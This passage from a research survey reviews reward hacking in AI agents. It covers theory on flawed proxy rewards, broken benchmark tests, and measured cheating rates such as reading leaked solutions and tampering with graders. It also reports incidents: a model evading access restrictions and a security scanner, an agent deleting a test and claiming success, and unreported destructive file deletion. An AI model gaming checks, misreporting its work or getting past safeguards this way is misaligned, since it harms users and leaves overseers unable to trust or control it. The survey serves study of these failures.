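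In the extremal variant, the score tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to maximise test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run. Higher coverage normally goes with better testing, but an agent can reach full coverage with tests that run every line and check nothing.

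In the causal variant, the score and the goal are correlated because of a third factor, so raising the score directly does not advance the goal. Careful programmers tend to write both tests and correct code, but an agent told to add tests can write them without the same care. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem with chat models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model trained on a learned reward may write longer answers that are no better.

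In the adversarial variant, someone with different goals exploits the measure. An agent does this when it reads the checking program's source code and copies the expected outputs. Manheim and Garrabrant also include incentives that backfire, such as a bounty on dead cobras that supposedly led people in colonial India to breed the snakes. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this variant aside because its models were too weak to use such strategies. Attempts to exploit the grader on SWE-Marathon show that current agents are strong enough.

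The remedies differ too. Repeating a noisy test reduces the effect of luck but does nothing about an agent that has read the answers.

### A perfectly capable agent

Harder optimisation tends to make all of these problems worse. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider the extreme case of an agent that optimises its objective perfectly. They argue that such an agent, given a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, tends to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want.

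One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. It is rewarded for reducing outages and for writing code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An incompetent agent would be harmless here, because nobody would accept its code.

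In their model, true rewards lie between −1 and 1. An agent that perfectly optimises a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes gets an average true reward of at most $\bar{V}$, with standard deviation $\bar{\sigma}$. This is far worse than what an agent achieves with no knowledge of its environment or of those wishes. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between these two levels. To stay above the threshold, the proxy $\hat{r}$ must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward $r^*$:

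$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar{V}+\bar{\sigma}/2)\big).$$

Here $p$ is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome. The other factor is the KL divergence between two weighted coin flips, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the designer needs a proxy that specifies roughly $1/p$ safe ones for the agent to be able to reach one.

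This bound depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If $p$ is one in a million, $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\bar{V}+\bar{\sigma}/2$ is 0.01, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, though the true requirement could be larger. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive amounts by assuming that the coding agent's designer needs terabytes to specify one outcome and must specify millions or billions of them. But picking out some safe outcome takes far less information than describing a particular one in full, unless hardly any outcomes are safe.

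The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is gives no information about the others. In practice, a user who objects to an unapproved flight purchase would probably object to an unapproved hotel purchase too, and a learned reward can capture such patterns. Another version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that such generalisation helps little in a predictable environment, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together.

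Current training differs from the model in other ways. The model assumes that the agent finds the exact optimum, but real agents learn from a limited number of attempts and still fail many tasks. It also assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about the environment, whereas real developers can correct a grader when they see it fail. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch any particular flaw, but they think there are too many possible flaws to rule out in advance. They also note that an agent deployed with frozen parameters isn't explicitly optimising a reward, so its safety needs separate study. The theorem doesn't cover rewards based directly on the agent's actions.

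Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a small amount of information about the true reward can make an agent better than an uninformed one, if the designer chooses the right proxy and limits optimisation enough. Like the KL penalty in GRPO, the limit keeps the agent close to a harmless starting policy. The theorem doesn't determine how strong the limit should be or how much the user would gain.

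### Errors that do no harm

Some faults in a reward hardly affect training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial according to how they affect the growth of the true reward. Their theory covers one prompt, a finite list of possible outputs and exact gradients. In the simplest case, training changes an output's logit $\ell_y$, the number that determines its probability, at the rate

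$$\frac{d\ell_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the model's average reward.

If a bad output's mistaken reward is still below average, the error is usually harmless because training still makes the output less likely. An error on a very rare output also has little effect, because the change is multiplied by the output's probability. But the probability required for the effect to stay small shrinks exponentially with training time.

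A grading error can even help. Suppose an agent produces a mediocre plan worth 0.6 in 30% of attempts, an excellent plan worth 1 in 1% of attempts, and worthless plans otherwise. The average reward is 0.19. Each plan's rate of change is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is $0.3 \times 0.41 = 0.123$ for the mediocre plan and $0.01 \times 0.81 = 0.008$ for the excellent one. Training therefore mostly reinforces the mediocre plan, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stall around such outputs for an arbitrarily long time. If the grader wrongly scored the mediocre plan as 0, only the excellent plan would have an above-average reward.

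This also makes partial credit risky. Shang and colleagues show that it can hold back training when the starting model is noticeably more likely to produce partly correct outputs than fully correct ones. Planner-R1's smaller model fits that description, yet it learned far more with partial credit than without it. The difference is probably due to sampling. With exact gradients, even an extremely unlikely output has some effect on training, but an agent that learns from sampled attempts learns nothing from a perfect plan it never produces.

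For the trip agent, leaving out consent is a harmful error. Buying at once is common, and it scores above average.

### From intent to prompt to test

Some of what the user wants is lost before grading begins. Belenky and colleagues describe a chain from intent to prompt to solution. The intent includes constraints the user takes for granted and alternatives the user has already rejected, but the agent works from a prompt that contains only part of this. They compare the gap between intent and prompt to the gap between a true reward and a proxy, because an agent can do exactly what was requested and still deliver something the user would have refused. However, they overstate Skalse and colleagues' theorem when they say that every non-trivial proxy has exploits. Exceptions include equivalent rewards and some proxies on finite sets of policies.

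Training adds another loss, because the success metric usually covers only part of the prompt.

| What is lost | Why the score misses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated limits | The user thought them too obvious to mention | Leave the grid's safety thresholds alone |
| Untested quality | It shows in the result, but nobody wrote a test for it | Fast code that nobody can maintain |
| Side effects | The grader checks the requested change and little else | A repair that breaks an untested feature |
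| Cost | Anything under the limit passes | Trips for 620 and 899 euros both score 1 |
| Consent | The final state doesn't show whether the agent asked | A non-refundable ticket bought without approval |
| Honest reporting | The grader checks the work but not the agent's account of it | A partial search described as complete |

Developers can write more tests for quality and side effects, and they can check consent by looking at the whole trajectory. Unstated limits are harder to check because they may not appear in either the prompt or the trajectory.

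Honest reporting also depends on the tools. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that a tool in MedAgentBench, a benchmark of medical-record tasks, reports success without writing anything. In AgentDojo, a security benchmark, a car-rental tool includes the end time in its confirmation but doesn't store it. An agent that repeats these messages misinforms the user.

### What maintainers would accept

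Programming is a good place to measure the gap because software maintainers regularly decide whether a change is good enough to include. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, an agent's change must pass one set of tests that shows the problem is solved and another that checks whether existing features still work.

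In a study from March 2026, four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those 265, even after the researchers allowed for inconsistency in the reviews.

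To allow for this, the researchers included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. Maintainers in the study accepted only 68% of these, so the researchers divided the models' merge rates by 0.68. A model with a merge rate of 34% therefore scored 50%. After this correction, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, compared with 35 points before it.

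The maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written changes, which suggests that their standards are partly personal. But personal taste in the finishing touches doesn't explain the whole gap. The researchers found a similar gap when they counted every passing change that a maintainer judged more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human-written changes met that standard.

The maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others for breaking existing code or failing to solve the problem, which the tests should have caught. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the pass rate rose sharply, but so did the number of passing changes that didn't properly solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, so newer models don't necessarily widen the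 gap between automatic scores and merge rates. Merge rates improved about 10 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, but that estimate is fragile. It falls to 4 points, with a large margin of error, when it includes only the leading models.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually revise their work after feedback. The researchers therefore don't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, and they think better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study is now over a year old, so the proportion may be different today. The study can't show whether training on tests caused the gap, because it didn't compare models before and after such training.

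### Tests that fail correct work

Tests can also reject work the user would accept. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark, drawn from problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions, or about 16% of the whole benchmark.

The maintainers found far fewer mistakes of this kind. They reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and would have accepted a change for only one. Both results can be true, because a test that can reject correct work is often applied to work that is wrong anyway. With only 27 problems, the true share of such problems could also be as high as 19%.

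OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes that audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. A review by AI agents under a researcher's supervision identified 200 of these as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Another review, in which five software engineers examined each flagged task, identified 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

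Some tests were too strict and required a specific implementation that the prompt didn't mention. Some prompts left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced, and others pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests had low coverage, which let incomplete work pass. The engineers selected low coverage as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

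The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. It probably passed some of these because their tests check too little. For others, it may have guessed a requirement missing from the prompt or reproduced the original solution from its training data.

### Credit for doing nothing

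An agent can score well without doing any work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses on τ-bench's airline tasks. It passed 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passed 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result for these is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing therefore passes them, although it never looks up the rule or explains it to the customer.

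Zhu and colleagues distinguish between task validity, which means an agent can succeed only if it has the relevant skill, and outcome validity, which means a passing score reflects real success. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its test inputs weren't varied enough.

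Newer benchmarks can have similar weaknesses. *TensorBench* (2026) used two language models as judges to check 1,393 coding runs for behaviour such as making empty changes, weakening tests and adding tests that pass whatever the code does. For five of the seven agents, the judges found such behaviour in at most 1.5% of the runs that counted. It was a bigger problem for Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1, so *TensorBench* treats their pass rates of 22.1% and 31.7% as loose upper bounds.

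### Faulty tests as training rewards

When developers use tests like these as rewards, the errors affect what the agent learns. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calculates how much error training can tolerate. Correct work becomes more common as long as

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{correct}) > P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

If tests pass 70% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones, the agent learns more slowly but still improves. If they pass wrong attempts more often than correct ones, the agent gets worse. Experiments on programming tasks with artificially added errors confirmed this.

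Real scoring errors often do more harm than random ones because a gap in a test suite can let the same faulty solution through every time. Suppose that 30% of an agent's attempts are correct, 5% use a faulty solution that always passes, and 65% fail. The tests also wrongly reject 10% of correct attempts. At the start, they pass 90% of correct attempts and 7% of wrong ones, which easily meets the condition above.

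*Rate or Fate?* models training as a form of natural selection, in which a type of attempt becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. Applied to these three types of attempt, the model gives the following results:

| Training time (arbitrary units) | Attempts that pass | Attempts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 30% |
| 5 | 90% | 77% |
| 20 | 96% | 45% |
| 40 | 99% | 10% |

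At first, the pass rate and the share of correct attempts both rise. Later the pass rate keeps rising while correct attempts become rare, because the faulty solution passes slightly more often than correct work does. If the tests had accepted all correct work, the share of correct attempts would have settled at 86%. The overly strict tests therefore make the gap much more damaging, even though only 5% of attempts exploited it at the start.

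Real training stops after a limited number of steps and often penalises drift from the starting model, so it may never reach the later rows. But the same pressure could arise on τ-bench's impossible tasks, where an agent that stays silent always passes, while one that tries to help the customer might change something by mistake and fail.

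## How often do finished agents cheat or overstep to complete a task?

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured how often the same four models cheated on three benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and only a cheat can pass them, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, another set of programming problems, they cheated on at most 2%. On the paper's own benchmark, which leaves the solutions in a folder the agent can open, they cheated on 23% to 45%. The models' ranking also changed, with GLM-5.2, an open-source model, cheating most often on the paper's own benchmark and least often on ImpossibleBench.

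A cheating rate describes how a model behaves in a particular test. It depends on how easily the agent can find a shortcut, how hard the task is to complete honestly, whether anyone has forbidden the shortcut, and what the researchers count as cheating.

### Shortcuts beside an honest route

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that an agent can complete honestly, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Thaman followed the common practice of leaving some of the grader's files where the agent can reach them, and planted no special weaknesses. The prompt was to complete the task, with no mention of cheating or oversight. A program then searched the agents' logs for six kinds of exploit, including tampering with the evaluation and faking one step's output to reach the next.

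Each task also had a harder version, with more data, decoys and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. These are the exploit rates for seven of the models:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

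All 13 models cheated more often on the harder tasks, where a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard tasks. The increase for each of the two Claude models is too small to be certain on its own. Thaman also checked 50 runs that the program had not flagged and found no missed exploits, but a miss rate of a few percent could easily go undetected in a sample of 50. A model that scored 0.0% may therefore still cheat on rare occasions.

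DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share a base model, which DeepSeek refined mainly with demonstrations to make V3 and trained directly with reinforcement learning to make R1-Zero. The gap between their exploit rates is far too large to be chance, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero. But all their training after the base model differed, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning alone caused the gap. The rates for individual task types are also less trustworthy than the overall rates. Thaman's sample sizes imply about 70 scored attempts per type, so a single exploit would give a rate above 1%, yet V3's reported rates by type range from 0.4% to 0.8%.

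Thaman then linked tasks into chains of up to seven, in which each task needs the output of the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth task being the first with a hidden check, since agents can test their own work on the earlier tasks. These results therefore can't fully separate the effect of hidden checking from that of length. Chains of much smaller tasks showed a similar trend, which hints that length matters too. At length five, exploits occurred in 2.3% of those chains, compared with 8.1% for the main tasks. But each model attempted only five chains of each length, so 8.1% is about five chains out of 65.

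Models that show their reasoning justified 72% of their exploits in writing, usually by saying that the shortcut was efficient. One R1-Zero agent, told to train a model and report its accuracy, made up plausible results and described this as prioritising a valid submission under time pressure.

### Shortcuts in the data

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, found much higher rates. They asked seven agents to build prediction models and to get the best possible score on a public test set. In one task, each sample belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and its target value is

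$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

An agent can learn the first term from the sample's features $x$. The offset $b_e$ differs for each entity and is unrelated to the features, so the agent can only get it from other samples of the same entity. Looking up the offset improves the score on the public test set, which contains the same entities as the training data, but is useless on a hidden test set of new entities. The second task plants near-duplicates of the test samples in the training data. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so an honest agent can't do better than 50%.

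Two language models judged the submitted solutions and labelled 57.1% as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-duplicates and 16.3% on the coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, although its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a rate of 0.0% on Thaman's standard tasks. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%, but it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs, and its rate in the rest was 46.8%.

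Much of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from how they define cheating. Prasad and colleagues told the judges to count as cheating any submission that scored well in public and badly on the hidden set, even if the cause was ordinary optimisation. But averaging an entity's earlier values is a standard statistical technique that works well if the same entities will appear again. In half of the runs, the instructions were to minimise error and didn't mention that the model should work for new entities. An agent that used this technique in those runs followed the instructions but failed to deliver what the user wanted, which is different from faking results.

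The other half of the runs included a rule against relying on leaked data, duplicates or overlapping entities. The rule left agents much less excuse, but the rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without it. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62.2% to 37.8%. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

Prasad and colleagues also found that six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges had labelled as hacking. Awareness included describing the shortcut as a good idea, so it doesn't necessarily mean that an agent thought the shortcut was wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented it as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its hacking runs and explicitly questioned its validity in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% and submitted the solution anyway.

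### A folder with the answers

Roth and colleagues avoided judges altogether. They took 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and added a folder containing each task's solution and tests, as if someone had left it there by accident. Monitoring software recorded every time an agent opened one of these files. Five agents attempted all the tasks under five sets of instructions:

| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | Hint about leaked information | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
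|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The first column probably overstates deliberate cheating. Roth and colleagues describe a note in the folder as a sign that agents shouldn't explore it, but the note only explains what the files are for. Opening a file also counts as a hack whatever the agent does next. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it, which a user could reasonably be happy with.

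The last two columns measure something closer to what a user would call disobedience. Four of the five models almost always complied in these conditions. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which opened the folder in 14 of 86 runs after an explicit ban. Its higher rate after a general warning could be chance. GLM-5.2 sometimes looked for gaps in the wording. In one run, after executing the files, it reasoned that the ban covered reading them but not running them.

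Clear prohibitions worked far better here than in BaitBench, perhaps because a forbidden folder is easy to recognise, while deciding whether a modelling technique counts as "leakage" takes judgment. Developers can't forbid a shortcut they haven't thought of, so Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition. That warning roughly halved the rate for four models, to between 12% and 25%.

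Agents usually found the folder early, and half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run. The risk of hacking therefore doesn't rise steadily with each added turn, at least when the shortcut is in the workspace from the start. Agents also hacked more on harder tasks, as they did in Thaman's benchmark.

### Breaking the rules of a security test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives agents simulated computer systems to break into. Each task has rules about which systems the agent may attack and how. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a run as cheating if the agent takes a shortcut to the goal that is outside that scope or that the rules ban. A language model reviewed recordings of the runs and may have missed some cases, so AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds.

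Each of the five models tried to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its 475 runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. With that many runs, each figure is uncertain by about three percentage points, so the true order of the three OpenAI models could easily be different. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated. The figures count attempts. AISI's staff reviewed the recordings by hand to keep successful cheats out of its published capability results.

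One task was impossible because AISI had configured it wrongly. The agent kept trying to finish it and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. An impossible task is the extreme case of a task that is hard to complete honestly, because under a plan-completion objective no amount of honest work earns the reward.

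Asking the agents afterwards did not reliably reveal whether they had cheated. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes acknowledged an action but said it was allowed. Reading their reasoning often didn't help either, because many agents wrote nothing about the action. Others considered whether it was cheating and did it anyway.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports much higher figures for similar work, based on tests of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Part of the difference arises because this figure is a share of passes, not of all attempts. Agents passed 41.5% of tasks, and 26.1% without cheating, so cheated passes made up 15.4% of all attempts, much closer to AISI's range. Many of the cheats were internet searches for published solutions, so the rate also depends on whether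 a solution is online and whether the agent can search for it. A strict prompt that listed banned behaviour and threatened automatic failure reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. For four models, however, a prompt against cheating increased that tendency.

Kouremetis contrasts this with an earlier audit by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of security challenges. NIST reviewed old logs made for other purposes, with different models on different benchmarks, and warned that its figures reflect what its review tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. An audit that counts only confirmed, successful cheating will find much less than one that counts every attempt.

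### A score that depends on how cheating counts

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found cheating while estimating models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, and The Decoder reports that it then tried to hide what it had done.

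METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, that is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Counting runs with cheating as successes raises the figure to more than 270 hours. METR considers neither number a reliable measure of what the model can do.

The gap is so wide because the longest of METR's tasks take a person about a day. The time horizon is the task length at which the success curve falls to 50%. If cheated passes on long tasks count as successes, the curve hardly falls within the range METR tested, so the 50% point lies far outside it. The lower figure may in turn be too low, since an agent that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it honestly.

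OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication because it drew on confidential information, but the post is still unflattering to the company.

### The newest models

By December 2026, the models that cheated least on one broad test did so very rarely. The test, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, was launched on 1 December by the AI safety company Gray Swan and reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test's design. Each agent faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

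| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The Claude and Grok figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the developer alone is a poor predictor of a model's rate.

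In one of the scenarios, which resembles the trip agent's unapproved purchase, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It completed the stated task by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

Each published rate is an average over the 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others would have a published rate of 0.8%. A user whose work resembled that one scenario would encounter cheating much more often than the average suggests.

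Tests of OpenAI's recent models on security work are less reassuring. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which a language model simulated every system the agent touched, so no real attack could happen. Asked only to complete a security evaluation, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity to see what the model would attempt. These results are compatible with Gray Swan's, which came from ordinary tasks and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. But a low rate on ordinary tasks is weak evidence about how an agent behaves in security work.

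### Knowing that it is a test

Low rates would also mean less if agents behaved well only when they recognised a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment from November 2026 that placed two Claude models in an environment with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With this line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

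Fable 5.2 may behave better when it believes someone is watching. But peralice's extra line also implies that the agent's behaviour matters, which is itself a hint not to cheat. In Roth and colleagues' test, a general warning that never mentioned a benchmark nearly halved Claude Opus 5's rate. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare peralice's line with one that asks for honest work without mentioning testing. The result also comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

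In peralice's unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, whereas Gray Swan reported the same rate for both. In the runs marked as cheating, Fable 5.2 had misreported what its solutions did, claiming slightly different numbers from those in its code. The graders seemed mistaken when peralice first skimmed these runs, and a user who read only the agent's summary would have had no reason to doubt it.

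Anthropic's audits suggest that its models are often aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal activity, and a judge rated whether the model was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a real choice. The judge found this in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema points out that the percentage doesn't show how the choices changed, or by how much.

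Awareness of being tested can lead a model to cheat. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs on a benchmark of hard web searches in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and then decrypted the answers. Test awareness could therefore lower measured rates of cheating in one setting and raise them in another, so researchers can't correct for it with a single adjustment.

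### Cheats that spread between agents

Most of these tests involve a single agent working alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. The agents were based on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before any teammate had submitted anything.

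After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated, including agents that rarely did so alone. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Among agents that had once seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none. Vaid changed only what the agents saw, so the exposure must have caused the difference. Testing agents alone could therefore greatly understate how often they cheat in a team that shares its work.

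### In real use

There is less evidence from everyday work because nobody plants the shortcuts or knows in advance what the right behaviour was. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research nonprofit Transluce, analysed 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe overselling of success and severe evasion of monitoring each appeared in about 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent removed a test it had failed to convert and told the user that it had converted the tests. Other agents merged code without permission or claimed an approval that a reviewing agent had never given.

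The 2% rate of severe overselling is lower than most of the benchmark rates, as one would expect when many sessions are easy and offer no shortcut. Someone who uses agents all day would still encounter it often. If sessions were independent, a developer would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one case in 50 sessions.

Users' complaints are mostly about agents that do too much. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from public posts, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Overeagerness accounts for 43.4% of the reports, destructive actions for 17.2% and reward hacking for 6.0%. About 3.4% describe severe harm. The reports are unverified, and they can't show how often agents misbehave because the number of uneventful sessions is unknown. They also overrepresent obvious problems, such as a deleted folder,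 compared with ones that may go unseen for months, such as a weakened test.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is the most detailed account of overstepping inside a company. It describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which also disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited group of staff access to the model and monitored its work. The model often kept trying to get around security restrictions, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

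In one case, the model had found a faster way to train a small language model for a public competition. Its user had told it to post the result only to the company's internal chat, but the competition's instructions said to submit results to a public website, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the restrictions on outside access, found one and posted the result. Other competitors built on it before OpenAI took it down.

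In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised its actions to avoid detection and openly told the user that this was the purpose. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that approved actions one at a time could miss their combined effect.

Much of what agents learn from training on whole trajectories is persistence, as Chen and colleagues' agent did. Persistence is useful when the obstacle is a badly formatted date, but harmful when it is a security barrier. A reward for completion alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

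OpenAI paused access to the model and changed several things before restoring it:

- It turned the incidents into new tests, and found that improvement on these tests carried over to safer behaviour in use.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long attempts. OpenAI had found that its models got worse at this as attempts grew longer, and reports that the training kept the model within its limits for longer.
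- It added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done and where the monitor had stepped in.

The second change suggests that some overstepping was more like forgetting a limit than defying it. A limit stated at the start of a task may be hundreds of turns back by the time it matters, while the goal remains in view. Forgetting can't explain the scanner case, where the model had just encountered the barrier and described its plan to get past it.

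OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model connected to other computers under its user's account for no good reason, and tried but failed to connect to some that belonged to other employees. In another, it tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command never ran. OpenAI saw no serious evasion in the first several weeks after restoring access, but it gives no rates. It had also designed the safeguards around the same incidents it replayed, so they would probably work less well against a kind of failure it hadn't yet seen.

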